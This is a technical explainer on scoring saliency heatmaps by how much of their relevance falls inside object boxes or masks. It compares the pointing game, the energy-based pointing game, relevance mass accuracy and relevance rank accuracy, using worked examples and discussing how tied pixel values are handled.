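# Scoring heatmaps by the share of their energy inside an object box or mask

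## Heatmaps, object annotations and the single-peak test

An image classifier gives an image a score for each of its classes, such as "zebra" or "canoe". A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, gives each pixel a number for how much it mattered to one of those scores. This number is the pixel's relevance. Most people see heatmaps as coloured overlays and judge them by eye, but comparing explanation methods over thousands of images requires a numerical measure. A common way to get one is to check the heatmap against a region marked as the object. The simplest such check uses only the pixel with the highest relevance. The energy-based pointing game, relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy use more of the heatmap.

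The marked region stands in for the correct relevance values, which nobody has. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as underdetermined, because there is an unknown for every input feature but only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of importance values fit. Each method uses its own rules to pick one set, and those rules visibly affect the heatmaps.

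### How the main methods make a heatmap

Gradient methods measure how fast the class score changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per channel, and the usual practice is to keep the largest absolute value. The maps show fine detail, but they often have strong values where there is no object.

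Class activation maps work on a coarser grid. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and each filter yields an activation map showing where it responded. The method adds up the activation maps of a late layer, weighting each by its importance to the class. In *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the weight is the gradient of the class score averaged over the activation map, and a final step sets negative totals to zero. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and derives the weight from the class score of the masked image. Both methods tend to give smooth blobs because the underlying grid is small (14 by 14 for the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a standard network in these experiments).

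Relevance propagation distributes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that the resulting heatmaps barely depended on the class. In a photograph with a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" map and the "elephant" map each highlighted both animals. Their contrastive version subtracts a second map, made for everything except the target class.

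Perturbation methods alter the image and measure how the score changes. Occlusion slides a patch across the image, RISE combines many random masks, and Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest region whose blurring makes the score drop sharply. In principle, these methods need no access to the network's internal layers, but they require many runs of the network per image.

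### Boxes and masks

An annotation marks a region as the object, using either a box or a mask. A box is an upright rectangle around the object, while a mask assigns each pixel to the object or the background. Boxes take less work to make, but they nearly always include some background. For example, a box around a bicycle contains mostly street.

ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most of the classifiers in this literature, has boxes. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) report in *Corner Cases* that these boxes cover all the validation images but only some of the training images, and that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied and verified them. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a smaller collection with boxes. COCO has everyday scenes, often with several kinds of object in one picture, and masks for 80 categories. In medical collections, clinicians usually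 draw a box or an outline around a finding such as a tumour.

Segmentation models such as Segment Anything can also produce masks, by turning a box into a mask of the object inside it. Fatima and colleagues tried this on ImageNet but went back to the boxes because the masks were not good enough for some objects. Generated masks therefore need checking before they are used to score heatmaps.

### The pointing game

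Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the single-peak test in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* and called it the pointing game.

1. Take an image and one object category that is present in it. Give the explanation method the true label, whatever the classifier itself would have predicted.
2. Compute the heatmap for that category and enlarge it to the size of the image.
3. Find the pixel with the highest value.
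4. Count a hit if that pixel falls on any annotated instance of the category, after widening the annotated region by a margin of 15 pixels. Otherwise count a miss.
5. For each category, divide the hits by the hits plus the misses. The final score is the mean of these accuracies over all categories.

The margin allows for coarse heatmaps. The class activation maps in the comparison were only 7 cells across in their shorter dimension. On an image whose shorter side is 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 pixels, and the position of the peak cannot be much more exact than that. Without the margin, a small object could count as missed even when the peak was in the right cell.

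Averaging over categories can change the score considerably. Suppose a method scores 90 hits in 100 on dogs and 2 in 10 on boats. Pooling all the images gives 84%, while averaging the two categories' accuracies gives 55%. Two papers that both report "pointing accuracy" may differ in whether they pool or average, and the choice will affect scores on a collection dominated by a few categories.

Zhang and colleagues used the boxes for PASCAL VOC (4,952 test images) and the masks for COCO (about 40,000 validation images), so the condition for a peak to be "on the object" is stricter for COCO. They also blurred the gradient and relevance-propagation maps slightly before looking for the peak, which raised those scores a little. They argued that the test is fair to very different kinds of heatmap because it needs so little post-processing. A heatmap can score a hit without covering the object, and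 the test does not measure the classifier's accuracy because the true label is given.

### What one pixel leaves out

The pointing game gives two heatmaps with the same peak the same result, even if one is concentrated on the dog and the other is spread over the whole picture. RISE, for example, gets 86.9% on PASCAL VOC with VGG16 in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, a 2019 paper that reran the pointing game on newer methods. This is the second-best result in that column of its results table. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) suspected that RISE is well suited to the pointing game, but that its random masks make the heatmap "too diffuse", which hurts its performance on tests that delete or insert pixels in order of relevance. Selvaraju and colleagues objected that the pointing game measures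 only precision, so they changed the protocol to measure recall as well, using heatmaps for the classifier's top five predictions.

Some heatmaps have no single peak. Fong and Vedaldi's masks have values clipped between 0 and 1, so many pixels can tie for the maximum. In the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper, they averaged the result over the tied pixels. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes a method that produces almost all-or-nothing masks. To play the game with these masks, the researchers had to sum the masks for four different areas and blur the sum. The resulting peak depends partly on the choice of areas and the width of the blur.

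### The centre baseline

The other problem is that people tend to put their subject in the middle of a photograph and fill the frame with it. Fatima and colleagues found that in ImageNet's boxes, most object centres lie close to the centre of the image, hardly any lie in the corners, and the objects occupy about half the image on average. A rule that always points at the central pixel will therefore score well, even though it ignores both the image and the model.

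Zhang and colleagues reported this rule as a baseline from the start. They also reported every score on a "difficult" subset of images where the target category covers less than a quarter of the area and at least one other category is present. Fong and Vedaldi adopted the same two conditions the following year, and the subset is sometimes associated with their paper. The second condition is included because a heatmap that highlights every prominent object, as relevance propagation did with the zebra and the elephant, can pass easily when the image has only one.

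The table compares the centre rule with plain gradients and contrastive excitation backpropagation, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues that is closely related to relevance propagation. All heatmaps come from the GoogLeNet network. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent on all images, then on the difficult ones.

| Source and images | Centre pixel | Gradient | Contrastive excitation backpropagation |
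|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, PASCAL VOC | 69.5 / 42.6 | 79.3 / 61.4 | 85.1 / 72.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, COCO | 27.7 / 19.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 | 53.8 / 48.3 |
| Fong and Vedaldi, about half of COCO validation | 27.93 / 17.86 | 36.40 / 28.21 | 50.95 / 41.99 |

On images like those in PASCAL VOC, a pointing score is almost impossible to interpret without the centre baseline. An accuracy of 79% is only 9.5 points above the centre rule's 69.5%, and some methods did worse than the rule. Relevance propagation on CNN-S, a smaller network, reached 68.1%. In the 2019 rerun, an older method called deconvolution got 67.5% with VGG16, while the centre rule got 69.6%.

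The difficult subset only partly helps. Its targets cover less than a quarter of the image by construction, so a random pixel would hit them less than 25% of the time, ignoring the 15-pixel margin. The central pixel still hits 42.6% of the time on PASCAL VOC. Small objects are evidently off-centre more often than large ones, but they are still not spread evenly over the frame. COCO is harder for the centre rule, and the gap between the full set and the difficult subset is smaller there.

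The two COCO rows also differ more than expected for the same test on the same network. Fong and Vedaldi traced the difference to resizing. They forced every image to 224 by 224 pixels, while Zhang and colleagues had kept the proportions. When Fong and Vedaldi ran the original code on images resized their way, they reproduced their own figures. The resizing lowered the gradient method's score by about six points, which is larger than the gap between many published methods.

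### Keeping a set percentage of the energy

Gu and colleagues found that simply pointing at the centre of the image was surprisingly accurate on ImageNet, so they made the game harder by looking at more of the heatmap. They define a heatmap's energy as the sum of its pixel values. They choose a percentage *p*, set a threshold so that the pixels above it hold *p* percent of the energy, and count a hit if those pixels lie in the object's box.

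If a heatmap's values add up to 200 and *p* is 50, one keeps the brightest pixels, in descending order, until their values add up to 100. In a concentrated heatmap, a few hundred pixels may be enough. A diffuse one may take ten thousand, and some of those will almost certainly fall outside the box. Diffuse energy, which the single-peak test cannot detect, therefore counts against the heatmap. When *p* is so small that only one pixel is kept, the test is the same as the ordinary pointing game.

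Gu and colleagues ran this test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with two networks. Accuracy necessarily fell as *p* rose. Their contrastive method beat ordinary relevance propagation throughout, but on VGG16, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, did better than the contrastive method for some values of *p*. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on *p*, and the test gives no rule for choosing it. Fong and Vedaldi had earlier faced the same problem in another task, when they used energy thresholds to turn heatmaps into predicted boxes. The best threshold was 10% for gradients, 70% for Grad-CAM and 95% for their own masks.

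Read literally, the hit rule is also severe, because one pixel outside the box turns a hit into a miss, however little relevance it has. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, instead measured accuracy as the fraction of kept pixels inside the box. They also redefined the percentage. Their "energy" is the number of pixels above the threshold divided by the number with any positive relevance, so it counts pixels without weighting them by relevance. The ranking of methods again depended on the chosen percentage, with one method ahead below 67% and another above it.

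Iwana and colleagues report an accuracy near zero for a heatmap of random points, at every energy level. If the score were the fraction of points inside the box, random points should score roughly the box's share of the image, which averages about half on ImageNet. A value near zero looks more like the result of the all-or-nothing rule of Gu and colleagues. The formula and the reported baseline seem to describe different tests, so anyone reusing the score should check which one the code computes.

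In both versions, the threshold brings more of the heatmap into the test but discards the differences among the pixels it keeps, so a pixel barely above the threshold counts as much as the peak. In the Score-CAM paper, Wang and colleagues dropped the threshold and measured the share of the heatmap's total relevance that lies on the object.

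## Computing the share of energy inside a box or mask

The inside share of a heatmap is the relevance inside the annotation divided by the relevance in the whole image. Computing it takes five steps and involves no threshold.

1. Compute a heatmap for the class of interest, with one non-negative number per pixel, at the size of the image. Coarse heatmaps such as class activation maps need enlarging, and heatmaps with negative values need a rule for removing them.
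2. Make a second grid of the same size, with 1 at every pixel inside the annotation and 0 everywhere else. If the network's input was a resized or cropped copy of the photograph, resize or crop the annotation in the same way. For a 500 by 375 photograph squeezed to 224 by 224, this means multiplying a box's horizontal coordinates by 0.448 and its vertical ones by 0.597.
3. Multiply the two grids pixel by pixel. Relevance outside the annotation becomes 0, and relevance inside it stays the same.
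4. Add up the products. This is the relevance inside the annotation.
5. Divide by the sum of the original heatmap.

With $R_p$ for the relevance at pixel $p$, and $M_p$ for the 1 or 0 that the second grid has there, the formula is

$$\text{inside share} = \frac{\sum_p M_p R_p}{\sum_p R_p}$$

where both sums run over all the pixels of the image. The result lies between 0 and 1, and many papers give it as a percentage. Multiplying the whole heatmap by a constant changes the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, so there is no need to bring heatmaps to a common scale first. In code, the calculation can be a single line. xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, a guide to a software package for time series, gives it as `sum(attr[mask]) / sum(attr)`.

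### A worked example

In a simple example, an image of 10 by 10 pixels has a box of 5 by 4 pixels, and the object fills 12 of the 20 pixels in the box. The heatmap has a value of 3 at each pixel of the object, 1 at each remaining pixel in the box and 0.5 at each pixel outside the box.

| Region | Pixels | Relevance per pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Rest of the box | 8 | 1 | 8 |
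| Outside the box | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Whole image | 100 | | 84 |

For the same heatmap, the inside share is (36 + 8)/84 = 0.524 if the annotation is the box and 36/84 = 0.429 if it is a mask of the object. The difference of 0.095 comes from the eight background pixels inside the box.

The brightest pixels are all on the object, so the heatmap would score a hit in the pointing game. But the inside share is only about one half, because the background outside the box has more total relevance (40) than the object (36), even though each background pixel has a sixth of the value of an object pixel. A faint background that a viewer would hardly notice on a coloured overlay can greatly lower a heatmap's score. The effect can be large in real images, where a small object may occupy a few thousand of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 input.

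### One ratio under several names

Wang and colleagues called the ratio the energy-based pointing game and computed it with boxes. Their version of the formula divides the energy inside the box by the energy inside plus the energy outside. Every pixel is either inside or outside the box, so the denominator is the heatmap's total energy.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) proposed relevance mass accuracy for its collection of computer-generated scenes, which comes with exact object masks. The metric is the relevance within the mask divided by the total relevance. The evaluation code that Arras published follows the steps above, multiplying the heatmap by a grid of ones and zeros, summing the product and dividing by the heatmap's sum. Relevance mass accuracy is the same ratio as the energy-based pointing game, except that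 it uses masks instead of boxes. In the worked example, the energy-based pointing game score is 0.524 and the relevance mass accuracy is 0.429.

"Energy" here means a plain sum of the values, as it did for Gu and colleagues, which may confuse readers from signal processing, where it means the sum of the squared values. Squaring would make a large difference. In the example, the squared values add up to 108 on the object, 8 on the rest of the box and 20 outside the box, which would give 0.853 for the box and 0.794 for the mask. Arras's code does offer squaring, but only as one of six options for merging the colour channels into a single heatmap before the calculation starts.

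The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) reports that recent studies frequently use the energy-based pointing game to compare explanation methods, and defines it with a box. In practice, papers differ in the region they use. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses the union of all the boxes of a class in the image. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) allows either a box or the mask of a single object, and *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses masks. Anyone comparing two published scores has to check which annotation each one used, since the example shows that this choice can change the result by almost ten points.

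Other papers use the same arithmetic under different names. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) calls it "Pixel Energy". *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) takes the absolute value of each pixel's relevance first and calls the result the "attribution mass ratio". The paper also uses that name for a second quantity, with regions derived from image brightness, and warns readers not to compare the two numerically.

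*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) uses an older, related measure, the mean relevance per pixel outside the box divided by the mean relevance per pixel inside it. For the worked example this is 0.5/2.2, or about 0.23. Lower values mean more concentration on the object, which is the reverse of the inside share. The paper used the ratio to measure how much a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, not to grade the heatmap.

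### Averages and empty heatmaps

The usual way to score a set of images is to compute the ratio for each image and then take the mean. Adding up the relevance of all the images before dividing would give more weight to heatmaps with larger totals. Suppose one heatmap has 90 of its 100 units of relevance inside the annotation, and another has 1,000 of its 10,000. The mean of the two shares is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, while the pooled ratio is 1,090/10,100, or about 0.11, because the second heatmap's total is 100 times as large. *Attribution Through the Decoder* averages the ratios image by image to avoid this weighting.

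A heatmap can also be zero everywhere, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. This may happen with Grad-CAM, whose last step sets negative totals to zero. *Attribution Through the Decoder* adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so an empty heatmap scores 0. *CENDRe* (2026), which applies relevance mass accuracy to time series, does the same. Arras's code has no such constant, so an empty heatmap fails its check that the result lies between 0 and 1, and the program stops. Skipping empty heatmaps gives a higher average than counting them as 0. If 20 of 500 heatmaps are empty and the others average 0.50, the overall average is 0.50 when the empty ones are skipped and 0.48 when they count as 0.

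### The Score-CAM experiment

Wang and colleagues introduced the energy-based pointing game to compare their method, Score-CAM, with seven others. They used a VGG16 network and 500 randomly selected images from the ImageNet validation set. They used only images with a single box for the target class, to keep the calculation simple. They left out images where the object takes up more than half the picture, because a heatmap can score well on those without locating anything.

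| Method | Inside share (%) |
|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 63.7 |
| Mask (Fong and Vedaldi's method) | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights) | 49.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients (gradients accumulated between a blank image and the real one) | 44.7 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 42.4 |
| Gradient | 41.3 |
| RISE | 36.3 |

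They took Score-CAM's lead as further evidence that its heatmaps contain less noise. RISE is last in the table, although it did well in the 2019 rerun of the pointing game. The images are different, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the drop fits Qi and colleagues' complaint that RISE's heatmaps are too diffuse.

The table has no row for a uniform heatmap, which has the same value at every pixel. Its inside share equals the fraction of the image that the box covers, so its average here would be the average box size. The paper does not give that average, which could be anything up to about 50% after the size filter. If it were 35%, RISE would barely beat a uniform heatmap and Score-CAM would beat it by about 29 points, whereas at 15% every method would be far above it. The ranking does not depend on this baseline, since all the methods were scored on the same images, but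 Score-CAM's 63.7% is hard to interpret without it. The table also does not show how much the scores vary between images, so the 1.2-point gap between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM may not mean much.

Wang and colleagues wrote that segmentation masks should be more accurate than boxes for this test, but left masks to future work.

### The Weighting Game

Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, computed the share with masks on everyday photographs. They presented it as a novel metric that extends the pointing game, and cited neither the Score-CAM paper nor the CLEVR-XAI paper. The ratio is again the same, but the mask covers all objects of the class in the image, so relevance on any zebra in a herd counts as inside. They also used a 9 by 9 window to widen the mask by up to four pixels on every side, because an object's outer edge may matter for recognising it.

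The widening resembles the 15-pixel margin in the pointing game and matters most for small objects. The mask of a 20-by-20-pixel square grows from 400 to 784 pixels, almost double, while that of a 100-by-100 square grows by only 17%. Because the widened mask contains the original, a Weighting Game score is at least as high as relevance mass accuracy on the same heatmap with the original mask.

The inside share can distinguish heatmaps that score the same in the pointing game, which checks only the peak. In one of their illustrations, a photograph of a zebra and a person, the "zebra" and "person" heatmaps each peak on the correct object, so both count as hits in the pointing game. But the inside share is 61.6% for the zebra and 14.7% for the person. Heatmaps for a horse and a boat had peaks that narrowly missed the object, even though 64.6% and 52.6% of their relevance was on it.

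The main experiment tested six explanation methods on the COCO validation images, using four networks trained on ImageNet, with the last layer of each retrained on COCO. The final score is the mean over all pairs of an image and a class present in it, so a photograph with five kinds of object counts five times. The table gives the results for two of the networks, the convolutional ResNet50 and ViT-B/32, a transformer that splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. Each cell gives the inside share and then the pointing accuracy, both in percent.

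| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.5 / 38.0 | 26.7 / 32.4 |
| XGrad-CAM | 30.5 / 38.0 | 16.2 / 14.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 24.5 / 25.9 | 16.5 / 16.3 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.1 / 29.3 | 23.7 / 26.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.4 / 29.8 | 27.7 / 32.2 |
| Layer-CAM | 20.3 / 28.8 | 30.6 / 34.2 |

On ResNet50, guided backpropagation has the lowest pointing accuracy of the six methods but a higher inside share than three of the others. The ranking also depends on the network. Layer-CAM has the lowest inside share on ResNet50 and the highest on ViT-B/32, so anyone claiming that one method "localises better" than another should also name the network.

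The pointing score is the proportion of hits, while the energy score is the average proportion of relevance inside the box or mask. A method could score 100% on pointing by hitting the object in every image, with only 40% of its relevance inside the box or mask each time. Raatikainen and Rahtu's conclusion that the pointing game is the easier task therefore does not follow from its generally higher scores.

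They also observed that on Swin-T, another transformer, Grad-CAM (14.6%) and Grad-CAM++ (13.2%) did worse than randomly distributed relevance would. Their results table omits that random baseline, but the remark implies that it is above 14.6%. The 16.2% and 16.5% in the ViT-B/32 column are then at most two points above it.

### Precision without recall

The inside share is a weighted form of precision, the fraction of selected items that are correct. If every pixel in the heatmap is either one or zero, the inside share is the number of ones inside the box or mask divided by the total number of ones, which is exactly precision. For a heatmap with graded values, each pixel counts in proportion to its relevance.

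The share does not measure how much of the object the heatmap covers. In the 10 by 10 image, a heatmap with a single lit pixel on the object scores 1 because all its relevance is inside the annotation, even though it covers only one of the object's 12 pixels. A heatmap that lights up all 12 and no others also scores 1. Selvaraju and colleagues' objection to the pointing game, that it measures precision and ignores recall, therefore applies here too.

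Arras and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a classifier may base its decision on part of an object, and a correct heatmap would then highlight only that part. Intersection over union, the common alternative, would give such a heatmap a low score. It keeps the heatmap pixels above a threshold, then divides the area where they overlap the annotation by the area that the two cover together. The single lit pixel would get 1/12, or 0.083, against the object's mask.

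Another disadvantage of intersection over union is that it needs a threshold. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* compares two kinds of heatmap and uses a different threshold for each, the mean value for one and the mean plus one standard deviation for the other, both chosen on training data. The inside share needs no threshold. It also keeps the differences between strong and weak pixels, which *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* gives as its main advantage over intersection over union.

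*CENDRe* uses relevance mass accuracy partly because it tolerates models that use only part of the annotated region. In one of its tests, a network has to tell signals containing a square from those containing a triangle, and the annotation marks the stretch of signal where the shape is. The paper's method emphasised the corners of the squares, while a competing method highlighted the whole square. Two of the three versions of the paper's method scored slightly lower than the competitor on a measure built from relevance mass accuracy, and the paper suggests partial coverage as one reason. But partial coverage alone cannot lower the score, because a heatmap that highlights only the corners still has a share of 1. The loss must come from relevance outside the shapes or from empty heatmaps that scored 0.

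The lack of recall is a problem when a heatmap leaves out something the model used. Wang and colleagues noticed that when an image contains several objects of the same class, Grad-CAM tends to highlight just one of them. If the classifier responded to three dogs and the heatmap shows one, the inside share can still be perfect. They could not have seen this in their own experiment because every image had only one box.

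*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* reports both the inside share and coverage, which is the fraction of the box that lies above a threshold in the heatmap. Coverage reintroduces a threshold, but it distinguishes a single lit pixel (1/20 of the box) from a heatmap that fills the box. Arras and colleagues' second metric, relevance rank accuracy, avoids choosing a threshold by taking as many pixels from the heatmap as there are in the annotation.

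## Computing relevance rank accuracy

Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of a heatmap's K highest-valued pixels that lie inside the annotation, where K is the number of pixels in the annotation.

1. Bring the annotation to the size of the heatmap and count its pixels. This number is K.
2. Sort the heatmap's pixels from the highest relevance to the lowest and keep the first K.
3. Count the kept pixels that lie inside the annotation.
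4. Divide by K.

With $T_K$ for the set of kept pixels and $A$ for the set of pixels in the annotation, the formula is

$$\text{relevance rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap A|}{K}$$

K must be the object's pixel count after any resizing. The network that Arras and colleagues tested takes 128 by 128 pixel images, while the original scenes are 480 by 320, so an object that fills 3,000 pixels of the original scene has a K of about 320.

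In the 10 by 10 example from the previous section, the mask has 12 pixels, and the 12 highest values in the heatmap are the 3s on the object, so the score is 12/12 = 1. The box has 20 pixels, and the 20 highest values are the twelve 3s and the eight 1s in the rest of the box, so the score is also 1. The inside share was 0.429 for the mask and 0.524 for the box. The faint background lowered the share but does not affect the rank score, because every background pixel outside the box ranks below every pixel inside it.

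### Where the measure comes from

Arras and colleagues named the measure and used it with masks. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) had already used the same count with boxes in *Restricting the Flow*. Their paper introduced an explanation method that adds noise to an inner layer of a network and estimates how much information each image region supplies to the prediction. To compare it with other methods, they counted how many of the *n* highest-valued pixels lay inside an ImageNet box of *n* pixels and divided by *n*. They left out images with large boxes. They preferred this count to a sum of relevance because a few extreme values can dominate a sum.

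They presented the test as a new evaluation method but labelled it only "bbox" in their results. Software packages credit the later paper. For example, the PyPI page of Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, lists relevance rank accuracy under Arras's name. It also lists a related metric, top-K intersection, which compares the annotation with the top *k* pixels. A large *k* limits the score for small objects. If *k* is 1,000 and the object has 200 pixels, at most a fifth of the top *k* pixels can be on the object. Setting *k* to the annotation's size makes a score of 1 possible for every object.

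### Precision, recall and overlap

Precision is the number of kept pixels inside the annotation divided by the number of kept pixels, and recall is the same count divided by the number of pixels in the annotation. Both denominators are K here, so precision and recall are always equal. Selvaraju and colleagues' criticism that the pointing game ignores recall therefore does not apply to relevance rank accuracy.

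Intersection over union also follows from the score. If the score is *r*, the kept pixels and the annotation overlap in *rK* pixels. Together they cover *K* + *K* − *rK* pixels, since adding the two sets counts the overlap twice. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{intersection over union} = \frac{rK}{2K - rK} = \frac{r}{2 - r}$$

A rank score of 0.5 corresponds to an intersection over union of 0.33, and 0.8 corresponds to 0.67. The rank score is higher than the intersection over union for the same pixels, except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal.

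The conversion works for a single image but not for an average. Suppose one method scores 0.6 on each of two images, and another scores 1.0 and 0.1. The first has the higher mean rank score, 0.60 against 0.55. After each image's score is converted to intersection over union, the means are 0.43 and 0.53. The second method is now ahead because intersection over union gives more weight to near-perfect matches.

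Relevance rank accuracy uses the K-th highest value in the heatmap as a threshold. The annotation sets K for each image, so unlike Fong and Vedaldi, the evaluator does not have to tune a threshold for each method. But the test therefore uses the object's size, which would not be available when using a heatmap to find objects in unlabelled images.

### Only the order of the pixels counts

Changing the heatmap's values does not change the rank score if the pixels stay in the same order and no ties are created or broken. Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant and squaring non-negative values all meet this condition, but only the multiplication is guaranteed to preserve the inside share. In the 10 by 10 example, adding 1 to every pixel lowers the box's inside share from 0.524 to 0.348, and squaring the values raises it to 0.853. The rank score is 1 in all three cases. Arras's code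 has six options for merging colour channels, including the Euclidean norm of the channel values and its square. These two options therefore always give the same relevance rank accuracy, although their inside shares can differ widely.

Negative values need no special treatment, since sorting puts them last. Taking absolute values changes the result, because a strongly negative pixel moves from the bottom of the order to the top.

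Arras and colleagues found that rank scores generally varied less from image to image than inside shares did. They expected this, because a few very high values outside the mask can add a lot to the heatmap's total but can occupy only a few of the K places. However, the rank score depends only on the order of the values, so a negligible contrast can score as high as a strong one. A heatmap with 1.001 on the object and 1.000 everywhere else gets a perfect rank score, while its inside share is 0.12 for the 12-pixel mask, almost the same as for a uniform heatmap.

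### The penalty for marking only part of an object

A perfect score requires the top K pixels to fill the whole annotation. Arras and colleagues claim that both of their measures, unlike intersection over union, tolerate a heatmap that marks only part of the object. This is true of relevance mass accuracy, but relevance rank accuracy gives such a heatmap a perfect score only if the rest of the object's pixels still rank above every pixel outside it.

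Suppose the network recognises the 12-pixel object by four of its pixels, and the heatmap correctly has high values on those four and very faint random noise everywhere else. The inside share for the mask is almost 1. But K is 12, so the top K pixels also include eight from the noise. Eight of the 96 remaining pixels belong to the object, so on average 8 × 8/96 = 0.67 additional object pixels are included. The expected rank score is (4 + 0.67)/12 = 0.39.

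In this case the rank score is no more lenient than the measure it was meant to improve on. A threshold that kept only the four bright pixels would give an intersection over union of 4/12 = 0.33. The 12 pixels kept for the rank score give only about 0.24, because most of the eight extra pixels fall on the background.

The claim holds only if the rest of the object still ranks above the background. If the other eight object pixels had values just above the noise, the score would be 1, however uneven the relevance on the object was. Methods that produce smooth blobs may often meet this condition, but they aren't guaranteed to, and a method that correctly gives zero relevance to parts of the object the model didn't use will score lower.

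Some results on the CLEVR-XAI scenes fit this account. As a basic check, Arras and colleagues scored heatmaps against a mask of all the objects in the scene, since the plain grey background should not matter to the answer. The three best methods put more than 90% of their relevance on objects, but the rank scores were as low as about 72%. Each question concerned a single object. A heatmap that marked only that object would have an inside share of 1, but it would mark fewer pixels than the rank score counts, because the mask of all the objects sets that number. Arras and colleagues do not break down the gap between the two scores, so some of it may have other causes.

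Another test used only questions about an object's colour, which a network could in principle answer from a small patch of the object. If the network did so and the heatmaps showed this, the rank scores should have dropped. The scores hardly changed, and those of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. Either the network used as much of the object for colour as for other properties, or the heatmaps did not reflect the difference.

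With boxes, the penalty applies even to a heatmap that covers the object exactly. If the heatmap in the example had high values on all 12 object pixels and noise elsewhere, the noise would determine which eight other pixels ranked high enough to count, and the expected score would be 0.64. To score 1, the heatmap would have to rank the background inside the box above the background outside it, for example the street between a bicycle's wheels above the street beside the bicycle.

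### Ties

The formula in Arras and colleagues' paper lists the top K pixels in strictly decreasing order of relevance, so it does not cover pixels with equal values, which are common in real heatmaps. Grad-CAM's last step can leave much of the image at exactly zero. Enlarging a 14 by 14 grid to 224 by 224 by copying each cell produces blocks of 256 identical pixels. Arras and colleagues and Schulz and colleagues both used bilinear interpolation instead, which removes most of the blocks by blending neighbouring cells, but an area where all the neighbouring cells are zero stays at zero. Saving a heatmap as an 8-bit image also creates ties, since it leaves at most 256 different values for 50,176 pixels.

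Ties affect the score only if the top K pixels include some but not all of a group with equal values, and that group has members both inside and outside the annotation. This does not happen with the original box in the 10 by 10 example, because the eight 1s fill places 13 to 20 exactly. If an annotator instead draws a looser box of 7 by 6 pixels around the original one, K becomes 42, but only 20 pixels have values above 0.5. The other 22 places have to go to some of the 80 pixels tied at 0.5, of which 22 are inside the new box and 58 outside.

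The score is 20/42 = 0.476 if all 22 places go to pixels outside the box, and 1 if they all go to pixels inside. The same heatmap and box can also give any value between these in steps of 1/42. The inside share has a single value, 55/84 = 0.655.

Breaking the ties at random gives a definite average. Let *a* be the number of pixels above the tied value and *h* the number of those inside the annotation. Let *t* be the number of tied pixels and *u* the number of those inside. Then

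$$\text{expected score} = \frac{h + (K - a)\,u/t}{K}$$

For the loose box this is (20 + 22 × 22/80)/42 = 0.62.

### How available code breaks ties

Most code does not break ties at random, and some has no defined rule for breaking them. Arras, in *Code to evaluate XAI explanation methods*, sorts the pixels with the `argsort` function of NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, then reverses the order and takes the first K. The NumPy documentation lists quicksort as the default and does not guarantee the order of equal values, so the result may depend on the library version or the machine.

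NumPy also offers a stable sort, which, according to its page on sorting, keeps equal items in their original order. This makes the score reproducible but introduces a bias. The code reads the image row by row from the top, so after the reversal, tied pixels at the bottom come first. Suppose the loose box is in the upper left corner of the image, and the original box is in the upper left corner of the loose box. The 22 tied pixels then all come from the bottom three rows, outside the box, and the score is 0.476. Moving the object, its heatmap and both boxes together to the lower right corner raises the score to 36/42 = 0.857.

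The time-series package xaitimesynth uses another NumPy function, `argpartition`, which separates the K highest values from the rest without fully sorting them. Its code in *Metrics* has no rule for ties either. For code built on PyTorch, a neural network library, the natural choice is `topk`. According to PyTorch's *torch.topk* documentation, the positions it returns for tied elements may vary between calls, so running the same evaluation twice could give different scores.

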